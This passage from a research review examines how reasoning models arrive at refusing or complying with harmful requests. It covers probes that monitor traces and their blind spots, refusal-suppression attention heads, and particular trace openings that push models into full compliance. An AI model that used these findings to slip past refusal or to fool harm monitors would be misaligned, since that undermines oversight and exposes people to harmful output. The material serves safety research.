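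The two studies share one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Ri and colleagues found the valley in it, while the accuracy of Chan and colleagues' probe levelled off. The studies used different prompts and labels, but the comparison suggests that a trained probe can still predict the outcome where $J$ is low. Always reading the last token of a sentence, usually a full stop, probably helps the probe because it makes the hidden states more comparable.

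### Reading every token

A probe can also run at every token of the trace, though the raw readings are very noisy. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) did this with seven reasoning models: one DeepSeek-R1 distillation, four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and two Gemma-4 models of 12 and 31 billion. The probe estimates the probability that the final answer will be harmful. When it used one token at a time, its estimate changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens.

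Predictions from a single token were also poor. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of data for each of the seven models. Over these 28 combinations, a reading at the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720. Combining information from all the tokens, known as pooling, raised it to 0.913 with an average over the tokens and 0.925 with a maximum. Single-token readings did worse than both in every combination. (In a conference abstract that apparently describes an earlier version with four models, Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported that average pooling was close to random. The later results contradict this.)

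The 0.720 figure understates how well a probe can predict from a single token, because three of the four kinds of training data did not contain the model's own reasoning. With training data that did, the last-token average rose to about 0.86, compared with 0.96 for maximum pooling. This result fits better with the other two studies, which each trained a probe on the model's own hidden states and got useful predictions from single tokens.

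Maximum pooling works as follows. A small neural network $\phi$ turns each hidden state into 256 features. For each feature, the probe keeps the largest value that has occurred up to the current token $t$, and it computes its estimate $p_t$ from these running maxima:

$$u_t = \max_{i \le t} \phi(h_i), \qquad p_t = \sigma(w \cdot u_t + b)$$

The maximum applies to each feature separately. The full probe does this in 12 to 14 layers, sums the results using a learned weight for each layer, and then applies the sigmoid. The probe is nonlinear because $\phi$ is a neural network.

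Take an invented example with two features, one that responds to harmful content and one that responds to caution, with $w = (3, -3)$ and $b = -1$:

| Token | Features | Largest so far | Reading from this token alone | Pooled reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
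| 5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The pooled reading stays at 0.80 at the third token, where the single-token reading drops. The pooled reading can still fall, as it does at the fourth token, because the caution feature has a negative weight. At the fifth token the harmful content returns, but the pooled reading doesn't change because neither feature reaches a new maximum. Pooling can therefore miss cases where the reasoning turns cautious and then returns to the earlier plan.

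Pooling also makes the curve flatter as the trace goes on. If the values of a feature were independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of a new maximum at token $t$ would be $1/t$, or 10% at the tenth token and 0.1% at the thousandth. Neighbouring hidden states are not independent, but new maxima will still become rarer. An average also responds less to each new token, because that token has less weight. A pooled curve that barely moves late in the trace is therefore poor evidence that the outcome is settled.

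### Harmful answers are not the opposite of refusals

This probe predicts whether an answer is harmless, which also limits what its curves can show about refusal. A harmless answer may be a refusal, a safe alternative or an ordinary reply to an innocent question. The main test set, from WildGuardMix, contains both harmful and harmless prompts, so a probe could score well just by recognising which prompts are harmful.

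One training method suggests that much of the score comes from recognising harm. Chrabąszcz and colleagues pasted conversations from existing datasets into a fixed template ending with "The above content is" and trained the probe on the datasets' own harm labels. The training data included none of the model's reasoning. With maximum pooling, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.959 on Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.972 for a probe trained on that model's own traces and answers.

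Cases in which the trace looks safe but the answer is harmful are harder to predict. They made up 3% to 12% of the samples, and the pooled probe caught only about 40% of these cases at a cutoff that falsely flagged 5% of the harmless answers. Some of the labels are debatable. In one case, Qwen3-4B's trace contained a plan to suggest only harmless prank calls, and its answer then proposed pretending to be a stranded hiker. The automatic classifier labelled the plan safe and the answer harmful.

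Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier, a curve classifier, on summary statistics of the whole curve, such as its mean, trend and last value. It helped most where the pooled probe was weak, adding 0.217 to the AUROC on average in the 34 of 112 combinations of model, training set and test set where the probe scored below 0.70. Part of such a gain can come from correcting a probe that ranks answers the wrong way round. On Aegis, another safety dataset, the pooled probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307, so reversing its predictions would have given 0.693. A curve classifier trained on WildGuardMix reached 0.802 on the same data, so reversal would account for only part of that gain.

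The second classifier improved gradually as it received a larger share of the trace, but the first 5% was nearly enough to predict errors in mathematics. The order reversed when Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured the trace in tokens instead of percentages. Prediction of harmful answers stopped improving after roughly 1,000 tokens, while prediction of mathematical errors was still improving at 4,000. The mathematics traces vary sixfold in length, so the same number of tokens covers very different shares of them. Whether a signal looks early or gradual can therefore depend on whether the trace is measured in tokens or percentages.

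### Why one signal looks early and another gradual

Ri and colleagues could predict much of the outcome at the first token, whereas in the s1.1 models Chan and colleagues found a steady improvement up to the end of the trace. Part of the contrast comes from the metrics. If a probe classifies a share $b$ of each class correctly, and a share $p$ of the answers belongs to the target class, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2pb}{2pb + 1 - b}$$

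With $p = 0.27$, an F1 of 0.50 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65%, and an F1 of 0.75 to 0.80 corresponds to 85% to 88%. Ri and colleagues' probes had balanced accuracies of 76% to 88% at the first token. So the s1.1 probe starts at least 11 points below those probes and ends about level with the best of them. These conversions assume that the s1.1 probe makes errors at the same rate in both classes and that $p$ is also 0.27 for the full traces.

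Class balance affects the level of F1, but it can't cause the rise. Every point on the curve is scored against the same final answers, so the share of safe answers doesn't change.

The two studies also used different prompts. Chan and colleagues used only harmful requests, mostly blunt ones, while Ri and colleagues used disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. The harmless prompts can't explain the strong early signal, because it also appeared among the harmful prompts alone. But responses to disguised requests may be easier to predict if some disguises nearly always work on a given model and others nearly always fail. Neither study tested this by running the same models on both kinds of prompt.

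Safety training does not explain the contrast well either. The early signal was strong in models with more safety training than s1.1, which could suggest that this training makes the decision happen earlier. But additional safety training did not strengthen the first-token signal in Ri and colleagues' tests, and $J$ was also high at the first token of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which Chan and colleagues count among the models without safety training after the reasoning stage.

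Cutting the trace short to get labels could by itself produce a gradual rise. The probe with the rising curve learned to predict what the model would answer if it stopped at that point. Suppose the model refuses 27 of 100 requests after reasoning and would also refuse 27 if it had to answer immediately, but only 14 requests are in both groups. If a probe predicted the model's answer at each point perfectly, its precision and recall for the final answer would both be 14/27 at the start of the trace, giving an F1 of 0.52. At the end, its F1 would be 1. The rise would come entirely from the model changing its answer, since the probe would be equally accurate throughout at the task it was trained on.

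Answers change depending on where the reasoning stops. Ri and colleagues cut traces to a fraction of their natural length and forced an answer. Most models complied more often the longer they had reasoned, with both harmful and harmless requests, but GPT-OSS-20B refused more often. Labels from shortened traces don't fully explain why predictions improve as the model reasons, though. Chan and colleagues trained separate probes for each distance, using the later answer as the label, and these probes also did better after more sentences of reasoning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues labelled only the answers that the models gave after their full reasoning, and their predictions also improved gradually.

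The design probably also makes the earliest signal in Chan and colleagues' data look weaker than it is. They trained the probe that produced the rising curve on the ends of sentences, so its first reading, taken before any reasoning, comes from a kind of position that may not have been in its training data. Their probes for specific distances did not have this problem but had very few examples. Ri and colleagues trained on the first token itself, with thousands of prompts.

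These handicaps apply to all five models that Chan and colleagues studied, yet only the s1.1 models improved steadily to the end, so models do seem to differ in how much the later reasoning adds. The curves for the two distillations may have levelled off because the probe had extracted all it could, with a good part of the outcome still unpredictable, and not because the early signal was strong. With the same conversion as above, their F1 for the immediate answer corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 73%, compared with 81% for s1.1-7B.

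## The drop in the refusal score at the end of thinking

The end-of-thinking tokens are a few fixed markers that separate a model's reasoning trace from its answer. Yin and colleagues found that in reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests, the refusal score stays high for most of the trace and falls sharply at these tokens, a drop they call the refusal cliff. They think that the model recognises the harm and intends to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention just before the answer begins.

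### How the curve is made

To train the probe, Yin and colleagues collected refusals by giving the model requests from AdvBench and keeping the answers that contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" in the first 32 tokens. For non-refusals, they used harmless prompts and answers from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Each of the 256 examples consisted of a prompt, a chain of thought and the end-of-thinking tokens. They trained the probe at the last of these tokens, where the cliff appears.

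The probe classified over 95% of the validation examples correctly and also did well on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Yin and colleagues rescaled every sequence to run from 0 to 100, so the closing markers line up in the averaged curve, but the same earlier position can hold different content in different sequences.

In the weakly aligned models, the average refusal score rises gradually, levels off at a high value, then drops abruptly over the last few tokens of thinking. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which resist harmful requests better, show little or no drop, and their scores may rise at the end.

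Yin and colleagues examined the drop most closely in two DeepSeek-R1 distillations, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Ri and colleagues found that in the Llama model, refusals and compliances move apart again at the end of the trace after moving closer together in the middle. The two results are consistent if the score falls mainly on requests that the model is about to answer.

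### Deeper layers and shorter reasoning

The cliff is larger in the deeper layers. *HARC* (2026), which compares the directions for harmfulness and refusal in chat models, offers a possible reason. It finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so if a model recognises harm but is about to comply, the difference should be clearest there. The larger cliff could also come from the probe. Yin and colleagues describe only a probe trained on the last layer, and if they used it on earlier layers too, it may have fitted those hidden states less well.

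They also cut the trace short at different points and inserted the end-of-thinking tokens, which forced the model to answer. With less reasoning, the refusal score dropped less and the model refused more often.

This result implies that the size of the drop depends on what the model has written before the end-of-thinking tokens. If those tokens suppressed refusal by themselves, they should also do so after a short trace. Compliance could therefore build up over the whole trace and become visible to this probe only at the end. In that case, the outcome would not be settled at the point where the score drops.

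### Scoring single attention heads

Each layer has a few dozen attention heads that work in parallel. Each head selects earlier tokens to read from and adds its own vector to the hidden state. The end-of-thinking tokens are the same in every trace, so anything specific to the request must reach them through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore searched for heads that lower the refusal score at these tokens.

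They scored one head at a time:

1. They recorded the head's output at the token where the cliff occurs.
2. They set the outputs of all other heads in the layer to zero and multiplied the remaining output by the layer's output matrix. This gives $\Delta h$, the vector that this head alone adds to the hidden state.
3. They put $\Delta h$ into the probe in place of the full hidden state and left out the sigmoid:

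$$s = w \cdot \Delta h + b$$

Suppose the probe has weights $w = (0.8, 0.4, -1)$ and constant $b = -0.2$. A head that adds $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$ gets a score of $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, and a head that adds $(-1, 0.5, 1)$ gets $-1.6 - 0.2 = -1.8$. The first head pushes towards refusal and the second towards compliance. The constant is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

A small number of heads, scattered over the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. Yin and colleagues call them refusal suppression heads.

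The score measures only what a head contributes directly to the probe's input. It misses the head's indirect effect through later layers. For example, a head in layer 10 also changes what layers 11 and above compute. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this indirect effect may be larger than the direct one. The paper studies both main parts of each layer, attention and the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. When Weng, He and colleagues altered attention in earlier layers, the model's leaning towards refusal shifted. Restoring the original output of the later MLPs removed much of this shift, considerably more than restoring the later attention did. Yin and colleagues did not examine MLPs, which they list as a limitation.

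### Switching the heads off

Yin and colleagues tested whether these heads affect behaviour by scaling the heads' outputs down to zero and renormalising the result to keep the model stable. They selected the heads with thresholds of 1%, 3% and 10%, but the paper is ambiguous about whether these are percentages of all heads or of the suppression heads. If they are percentages of all heads, 3% is about 24 of the 784 heads in the 7B distillation and 31 of the 1,024 in the 8B one.

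With 3% of the heads switched off, the attack success rate fell below 10%. Without any change, the two distillations had these rates:

| Model | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.2% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 19.0% |

The experiment is good evidence that the heads influence whether the model gives a harmful answer, but weaker evidence that they suppress refusal. The safety classifier, LlamaGuard-4, judged only whether each answer was harmful, so a garbled answer would lower the attack success rate just as a refusal does. Yin and colleagues warn that switching off many heads can make the model's output collapse, so they switched off at most 3% when generating answers. They do not describe a control that switches off the same number of randomly chosen heads, which would show how much of the effect comes from general damage.

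Yin and colleagues also do not report testing the model on harmless requests or mathematics with the heads switched off, so the side effects are unknown. A model that complied less with all requests, including harmless ones, would also look safer on these two benchmarks. They point out that one activation can serve several functions, which makes it hard to change safety behavior without affecting anything else.

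The experiment doesn't show where in the text the heads act, either. Yin and colleagues identified them at the end of the trace but apparently switched them off throughout generation, which may have altered the reasoning itself. Switching them off only at the end-of-thinking tokens would test whether the cliff causes the harmful answers.

Yin and colleagues also use the size of the cliff to select examples for safety training. They selected 700 of 40,000 examples (1.7% in the abstract, 1.3% in the introduction). Training on these lowered the 7B distillation's attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 31.2% to 3.0%, compared with 1.0% after training on the full set. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 0.7 points with the selected examples and 2.5 points with the full set.

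### Heads that support refusal

Other heads seem to do the opposite. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu et al., 2025) studied Qwen3-4B, which can run with thinking on or off. With thinking off, the reasoning is an empty span between its opening and closing markers. Yan and colleagues looked for heads that attend strongly to this span when the model generates its first token in response to a harmful request. One of them, head 16 in layer 10, attends to the empty span with thinking off and to the word "assistant" in the chat format with thinking on.

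They interpret this shift as a mechanism that reduces rationalisation and so makes refusal possible. The shift alone is weak evidence for this, because when a normal trace is about to begin there is no empty span, and the head has to attend to something else.

Yan and colleagues also removed these heads, which lowered a refusal probe's readings at the token between the markers more than removing random heads did. They describe this as a lower refusal rate, but the result is based on probe readings with thinking off, not on counts of actual refusals.

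| | Refusal suppression heads | Heads in *When Thinking Backfires* |
|---|---|---|
| Reported role | Lower the refusal score | Support refusal |
| Location | Deeper layers | Mostly lower layers |
| How researchers found them | Contribution to the probe at the end of thinking | Attention to the empty thinking span |
| Effect of removing them | Fewer harmful answers | Lower readings of a refusal probe |

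These findings are compatible. A model can have heads of both kinds, and Yin and colleagues also found heads that contribute positively to refusal. The two studies examined different models and different points in the text, and neither checked its own models for the kind of heads the other found.

In both studies, more thinking led to less refusal. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, turning on thinking raised the share of harmful answers in all four Qwen3 models that Yan and colleagues tested. The share rose from 15.4% to 22.9% in the 4B model and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32B model. Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in Qwen3-Thinking, a closely related model. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that thinking can make a model comply more often without producing a cliff.

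The content of the trace also affects how often the model gives harmful answers. Yan and colleagues inserted sentences that committed the model to a low-effort style of reasoning, such as looking for simple confirmation without rechecking the logic. These sentences raised the rate of harmful answers by about 10% on average over eight models, compared with instructions to avoid the style. Each of the three styles they tried raised the rate in six or seven of the eight models. If heads at the end of the trace carry information from the reasoning to the answer, that information could include this kind of content.

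Yan and colleagues also found that changing parts of a model involved in refusal can affect other tasks. When they set to zero the MLP neurons whose activity was most closely tied to refusal, the rate of harmful answers rose by 13.3% on average, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2%, compared with 7.3% when they did the same to random neurons. They did not switch off attention heads in this experiment.

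### Recognition of harm or intention to refuse

The main problem with interpreting the refusal cliff is that the plateau of high scores before it may show only that the model has recognised the harm, because harm and refusal always went together in the probe's training data.

The probe must be detecting more than harm at the last token, because its score drops there for harmful requests that the model goes on to answer. Zhao and colleagues found a shift from harm to refusal in chat models, across the markers that close the user's turn. If the same shift happens around the end-of-thinking tokens, the score can drop sharply even if the model never intended to refuse.

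Take an invented probe that gives some weight to harm and more to the coming answer:

$$\text{refusal score} = \sigma(a + 2r)$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The value of $r$ is 0 throughout the reasoning, because no refusal or compliance has formed yet. At the last token, it becomes 1 if the model is about to refuse and −1 if it is about to comply.

| Request and outcome | Score in mid-trace | Score at the last token |
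|---|---|---|
| Harmful, model complies | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Harmful, model refuses | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Harmless, model answers | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The refusal score reaches the same plateau during thinking whether the model eventually complies or refuses. At the end of thinking, the score drops sharply if the model complies and rises if it refuses. There was no intention to refuse in the middle of the trace in either case.

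The well-aligned models have no cliff under the same method, which shows that the end-of-thinking tokens do not lower the score by themselves. But the invented probe reproduces this difference between models too, so the difference can't establish what the plateau means. The plateau was also about as high in the weakly aligned models as in well-aligned versions of the same family. If it measured an intention to refuse, models that often comply would have to intend refusal as strongly as models that don't. It seems more likely that both recognise harm equally well.

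The experiment with the heads is a better reply, because it shows that the probe can find parts of the model that affect behaviour. However, Yin and colleagues scored the heads at the end of the trace, where the probe seems to detect more than harm, so we can infer little about the plateau from the experiment.

Yan and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they measured harm and refusal separately. They built each probe by taking the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of requests, then projected new hidden states onto it. For the harm probe, the groups were harmful and harmless requests. For the refusal probe, they were harmful requests that Qwen3-4B had refused and harmful requests it had fulfilled, so detecting harm alone would not separate them. During the reasoning, the harm probe clearly separated its two groups, but the refusal probe's scores for refused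 and fulfilled requests overlapped.

This supports the view that the plateau reflects recognition of harm, but the reasoning may still contain information about the outcome. Yan and colleagues averaged their readings over many tokens of the trace, and a difference between averages can miss what a trained probe detects. Chan and colleagues, who also used only harmful requests, could partly predict from the middle of a trace whether the answer would be safe. But a probe trained to find that information is different from one trained on refusals of harmful requests and harmless conversations.

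### When the refusal forms

Weng and colleagues followed harm and refusal through the reasoning of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. To measure refusal, they converted a hidden state into scores for possible next tokens and compared refusal words with compliance words:

$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

$R$ and $C$ are the sets of refusal and compliance words, and $z_r(h)$ is the score of word $r$ as the next token. If the refusal words have eight times the total weight of the compliance words, the value is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Weng and colleagues calculated how much each attention or MLP update changed this value, subtracted the average change for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and summed the differences across layers.

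A separate probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts throughout the reasoning, although less well than at the beginning and end. The MLPs contributed only weakly to refusal a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace. Their contribution jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the answer. With thinking off, it was 13.94 at the same position, so most of the contribution does not depend on a written trace.

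On this account, refusal mostly forms at the start of the answer. A model that complies would then have failed to form a refusal, whereas Yin and colleagues believe it had one and suppressed it. Weng and colleagues also compared 18 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Harmfulness was already readable before post-training and did not become systematically easier to read afterwards, but the MLPs' contribution to refusal increased in all 18 models. This could explain why weakly and well-aligned models have similar plateaus.

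But their measure has its own bias. It detects refusal through the words the model might write next, and in the middle of a trace the next word is seldom the start of an answer. A model that was already certain to refuse could still score low there. The measure can therefore show when the model is about to write a refusal, but it may miss that the refusal was settled earlier.

### Using the probe away from its training position

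Yin and colleagues' probe has a similar difficulty, because they trained it only at the last token before the answer. In a model's last layer, much of the hidden state concerns the next word. For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a late-layer probe in Qwen3-1.7B for refusals due to missing knowledge. Nearly all of these refusals opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe had learned to detect those opening words. The ten tokens most closely aligned with it were all versions of "as".

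Yin and colleagues' probe may likewise have learned to detect an upcoming "I'm sorry". No such opening is due in the middle of the reasoning, so the score there would have to depend on something else, perhaps the topic. Yang and colleagues found that even at the first token of the trace, the deep layers favour words such as "Okay" whether or not the output turns out harmful. A late-layer reading can therefore reflect the format of the text more than the final outcome.

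The training may also have been very short. Yin and colleagues report five passes over the data with a batch size of 256. If the 256 examples were the whole dataset, they updated the weights only five times. A probe stopped that early still depends on its random starting weights, and what it has learned roughly follows the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* found that this difference picks up a good deal of information about topic, whereas the trained probe relies mainly on the opening words. Random starting weights would be unlikely to produce the same curve in several models, but the influence of topic could.

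Even at the last token, the refusal score should not be taken as the model's actual refusal rate. On JailbreakBench, switching off 10% of the heads could more than double this score. Since the score is a probability and can't exceed 1, its original average must have been below 0.5 in at least one model. Yet about 68% of the answers from each of the two distillations were not harmful. If the doubling occurred in one of these two, the probe predicted far fewer refusals than there were harmless answers. Some of these answers may have been harmless without being refusals, or the probe may have missed refusals unlike those in AdvBench.

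Training a separate probe for each position in the trace, as Ri and colleagues did for positions in the prompt, could remove much of this uncertainty. The probes would have to be trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered. If they confidently predicted refusal in the middle of traces that end in compliance, and were usually right about other traces at the same point, that would be good evidence that the model had been likely to refuse before it switched to complying.

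## Restarting the model from partial reasoning: when the outcome is settled

A probe's reading in the middle of a trace may reflect harmfulness, the topic or the next word rather than whether the model will refuse. Restarting the model many times from the same point avoids this problem by measuring directly how often it goes on to refuse.

### Several traces for the same prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues began with complete traces. They used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five existing collections. For this experiment they added 500 more borderline prompts, because GPT-OSS-20B refused most of the original set. Each of their four models wrote five independent traces per prompt and then five answers from each trace, for up to 25 answers per prompt. The researchers left out the few traces that hit the token limit.

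StrongREJECT, their automatic judge, scored each answer for compliance:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

Refusal is coded as 0 or 1, and the judge's two ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a detailed, convincing harmful answer scores 1.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then compared the standard deviation across all 25 answers to a prompt with the standard deviation across the five answers from a single trace, averaged over the five traces. Suppose every answer scores 0 or 1 and ten of the 25 comply. The standard deviation across all 25 is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6}$, or about 0.49. If the ten compliances are all the answers from two traces, the standard deviation within each trace is 0, and the trace fully determines the outcome. If each trace instead produced two compliances and three refusals, the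 standard deviation within each trace is also about 0.49, and it makes no difference which trace the model wrote.

The real averages lie between these extremes:

| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
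| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Part of the fall comes from the small number of answers per trace. Suppose the trace has no influence, and one of 25 answers, five from each of five traces, happens to comply. The standard deviation over all 25 answers is 0.20. It is 0.4 within the trace that produced the complying answer and 0 within the other four, so the average within traces is 0.08, a fall of 59%. For evenly split prompts, the bias is only about 12%. The averages for the first three models are therefore weak evidence by themselves that the trace affects the answer, but the 93% fall for GPT-OSS-20B is larger than this bias can explain.

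Individual prompts give much stronger evidence. For some prompts, all five answers from each trace agreed, but the traces disagreed with one another. If each answer were an independent coin flip, the chance of every trace being unanimous, with two traces giving one outcome and three the other, would be less than one in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts with this kind of pattern in each of the two models they went on to study.

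On these prompts the text of the trace must cause the difference, because all 25 runs use the same model and prompt and differ only in their sampled tokens. We can't tell from this which property of the text matters. It could be an argument in the middle of the trace or a few words at the start.

In the two DeepSeek-R1 distillations, answers still varied noticeably when the whole trace was fixed. For some prompts, whether the model refuses may not be settled until it begins its answer. But the compliance score also depends on how detailed a harmful answer is, so some of this variation may be differences in detail among answers that all comply.

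### Cutting the trace after each sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces after each sentence to find where the outcome is settled. From each cut, the model wrote the rest of the reasoning and an answer ten times. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, using 32 prompts per model drawn at random from those where the choice of trace clearly decided the outcome.

In the distilled Llama model, the variation between restarts fell sharply near the start of the trace and stayed low. In many cases it had almost disappeared after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually over the whole trace.

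The average over 32 prompts would decline smoothly even if every trace settled abruptly, as long as they settled at different sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues also plotted the compliance score after each sentence for individual traces of three prompts per model. The GPT-OSS-20B traces changed more gradually in these plots too, so averaging probably doesn't fully explain the smooth decline.

The horizontal scale may also exaggerate the contrast, because it shows position as a share of the trace and GPT-OSS-20B can refuse after very little reasoning. Its trace for a request to poison the neighbours' pets has four sentences. If the outcome were settled after the first sentence, that point would appear a quarter of the way along the scale, but in a 40-sentence trace it would appear a fortieth of the way along.

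The difference may come from training. The Llama model learned to reason by imitation, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to recall safety rules in its reasoning and apply them. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may reproduce the form of deliberation without its full function. They also point out that the two models differ in size. With only one model of each kind, any other difference between them could also be responsible.

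### Openings that change the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested the opening sentence directly. They took first sentences from the Llama model's own traces, made the model start with each of them, and let it finish 15 times. They repeated this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher. One of the prompts asks the model to educate someone on how to commit identity theft and use stolen credit cards:

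| Opening, after "Okay, so" | Compliance score, Llama 8B | Compliance score, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "I came across this really concerning question where someone is asking…" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft…" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft…" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone could commit identity theft…" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
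| "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone…" | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The second and third openings cover the same subject and contain no argument for or against helping, but the Llama model complied almost fully after one and never after the other.

Across the six prompts for which Yamaguchi and colleagues list results, some of these openings describe a request that another person has made, and others take up the task as the model's own. Of the 28 openings listed, nine state that someone or "the user" is asking for something, and none of these had a compliance score above 0.07 in the Llama model. Another 14 present the task as the model's own question or assignment, and their scores run from 0.18 to 0.99, with an average of about 0.75. This count was made after the fact and covers only six prompts, but it suggests why such similar sentences have such different effects. A sentence about someone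 asking for something harmful leads naturally to considering what that person wants, whereas "I need to figure out how to" leads naturally to working on the task.

Smaller differences in wording also affect the score. For a request about stealing personal information, the Llama model scored 0.86 with an opening that used the phrase "how someone might steal" and 0.48 with an otherwise identical opening that used "how to steal".

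In their ICML 2026 abstract, Yamaguchi and colleagues write that the opening sentence "can fully determine" the decision. This happened with about half of the 28 openings. All 15 runs of the Llama model scored 0 after each of ten openings, and nearly all runs complied fully after three others. After each of the remaining 15, some runs complied and others refused. After "how to steal", for example, the model was still about as likely to comply as not, with an average score of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.45.

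The scores in the Qwen model were broadly similar. Yamaguchi and colleagues think both models may have inherited the link between openings and outcomes from DeepSeek-R1. They took all the openings from the Llama model and did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself or a model with a different teacher. If such a model responded the same way, the link would more likely come from how language models generally continue these openings.

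### What the choice of prompts does to the result

To qualify for the sentence experiment, a prompt needed a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across all its answers and an average standard deviation within traces of no more than 0.03. If every answer scores 0 or 1 and all five traces are complete, a prompt meets both conditions only when all five answers from each trace agree, with two traces getting one score and three getting the other. All the example prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues list have this two-to-three split.

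Because of this selection, variation must be close to its maximum before the first sentence and close to zero after the last, so only the curve's path between these points is a finding. The experiment can show where the outcome is settled when the trace decides it, but not how often the trace does so.

Such prompts are a minority for GPT-OSS-20B. The standard deviation per prompt averages 0.045 over the whole set, and each selected prompt has a standard deviation of at least 0.43, so at most $0.045/0.43$, or about 10%, of the prompts can have qualified. For most of the rest, the model refused every time. The same calculation for the distilled Llama model gives an upper limit of 49%, which is too loose to be very useful.

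The selection also leaves out prompts whose outcome is still unsettled when the reasoning ends. For these, the outcome might be settled only when the model moves from the reasoning trace to the answer. Averages over the selected prompts can't rule this out.

### How much the answer varies after part of the reasoning

Ri and colleagues ran restarts on their full pools of harmful and benign prompts, with no selection for prompts where the trace matters. They sampled eight traces per prompt and cut each after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut, the model gave eight final answers without reasoning any further. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight, the measure of how open the outcome is at that cut is

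$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With seven refusals and one compliance, $q$ is 0.875 and the measure is $4 \times 0.875 \times 0.125$, or about 0.44. If a fair coin decided each of the eight answers, the measure would average 0.875 instead of 1, because eight flips often split unevenly.

After 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the prefix grew. Ri and colleagues describe this as near zero and conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the course set by the prefix.

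An average of this size could reflect a little uncertainty everywhere or a lot of it on some prompts. If every prefix were equally uncertain, an average of 0.2 would mean that the less common answer appeared about 6% of the time. If each prefix were instead either fully settled or an even split, the same average would mean that 23% were even splits.

The measure also cannot detect a reversal between cuts. Suppose all eight answers after 20% of a trace comply, and all eight after the full trace refuse. The measure is 0 at both cuts, although the reasoning in between changed every answer. Ruling this out would require following $q$ itself along each trace. The earlier results on shortened traces showed that answers do shift to some extent, since most of the models complied more often the longer they had reasoned.

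It would also help to know how open the outcome was before the reasoning began. The earliest cut comes after 20% of the trace, which in a long trace includes many sentences. By then, the measure would already be low if the first sentence had settled the outcome, as it sometimes does in the distilled Llama model, and just as low if the prompt had.

### Whether changes of mind in the text matter

Reasoning traces often appear to weigh a request. A model may list reasons to refuse, then raise the possibility that the user is a novelist, then return to the reasons to refuse. To test whether such shifts affect the answer, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. They looked for changes of stance, where the text switches between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance.

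For every change, they cut the trace at two points. One was the last sentence with the old stance and the other the last sentence with the new one. They took 100 final answers from each cut and compared the refusal rates, $q_{\text{pre}}$ and $q_{\text{post}}$:

$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{post}} - q_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the text turned toward refusal and −1 if it turned toward compliance. Suppose the text turns toward compliance and the refusal rate falls from 0.60 to 0.35. Then $\Delta = -1 \times (-0.25) = 0.25$, which is positive because the answers shifted in the same direction as the text. If the rate had risen to 0.70, $\Delta$ would be −0.10.

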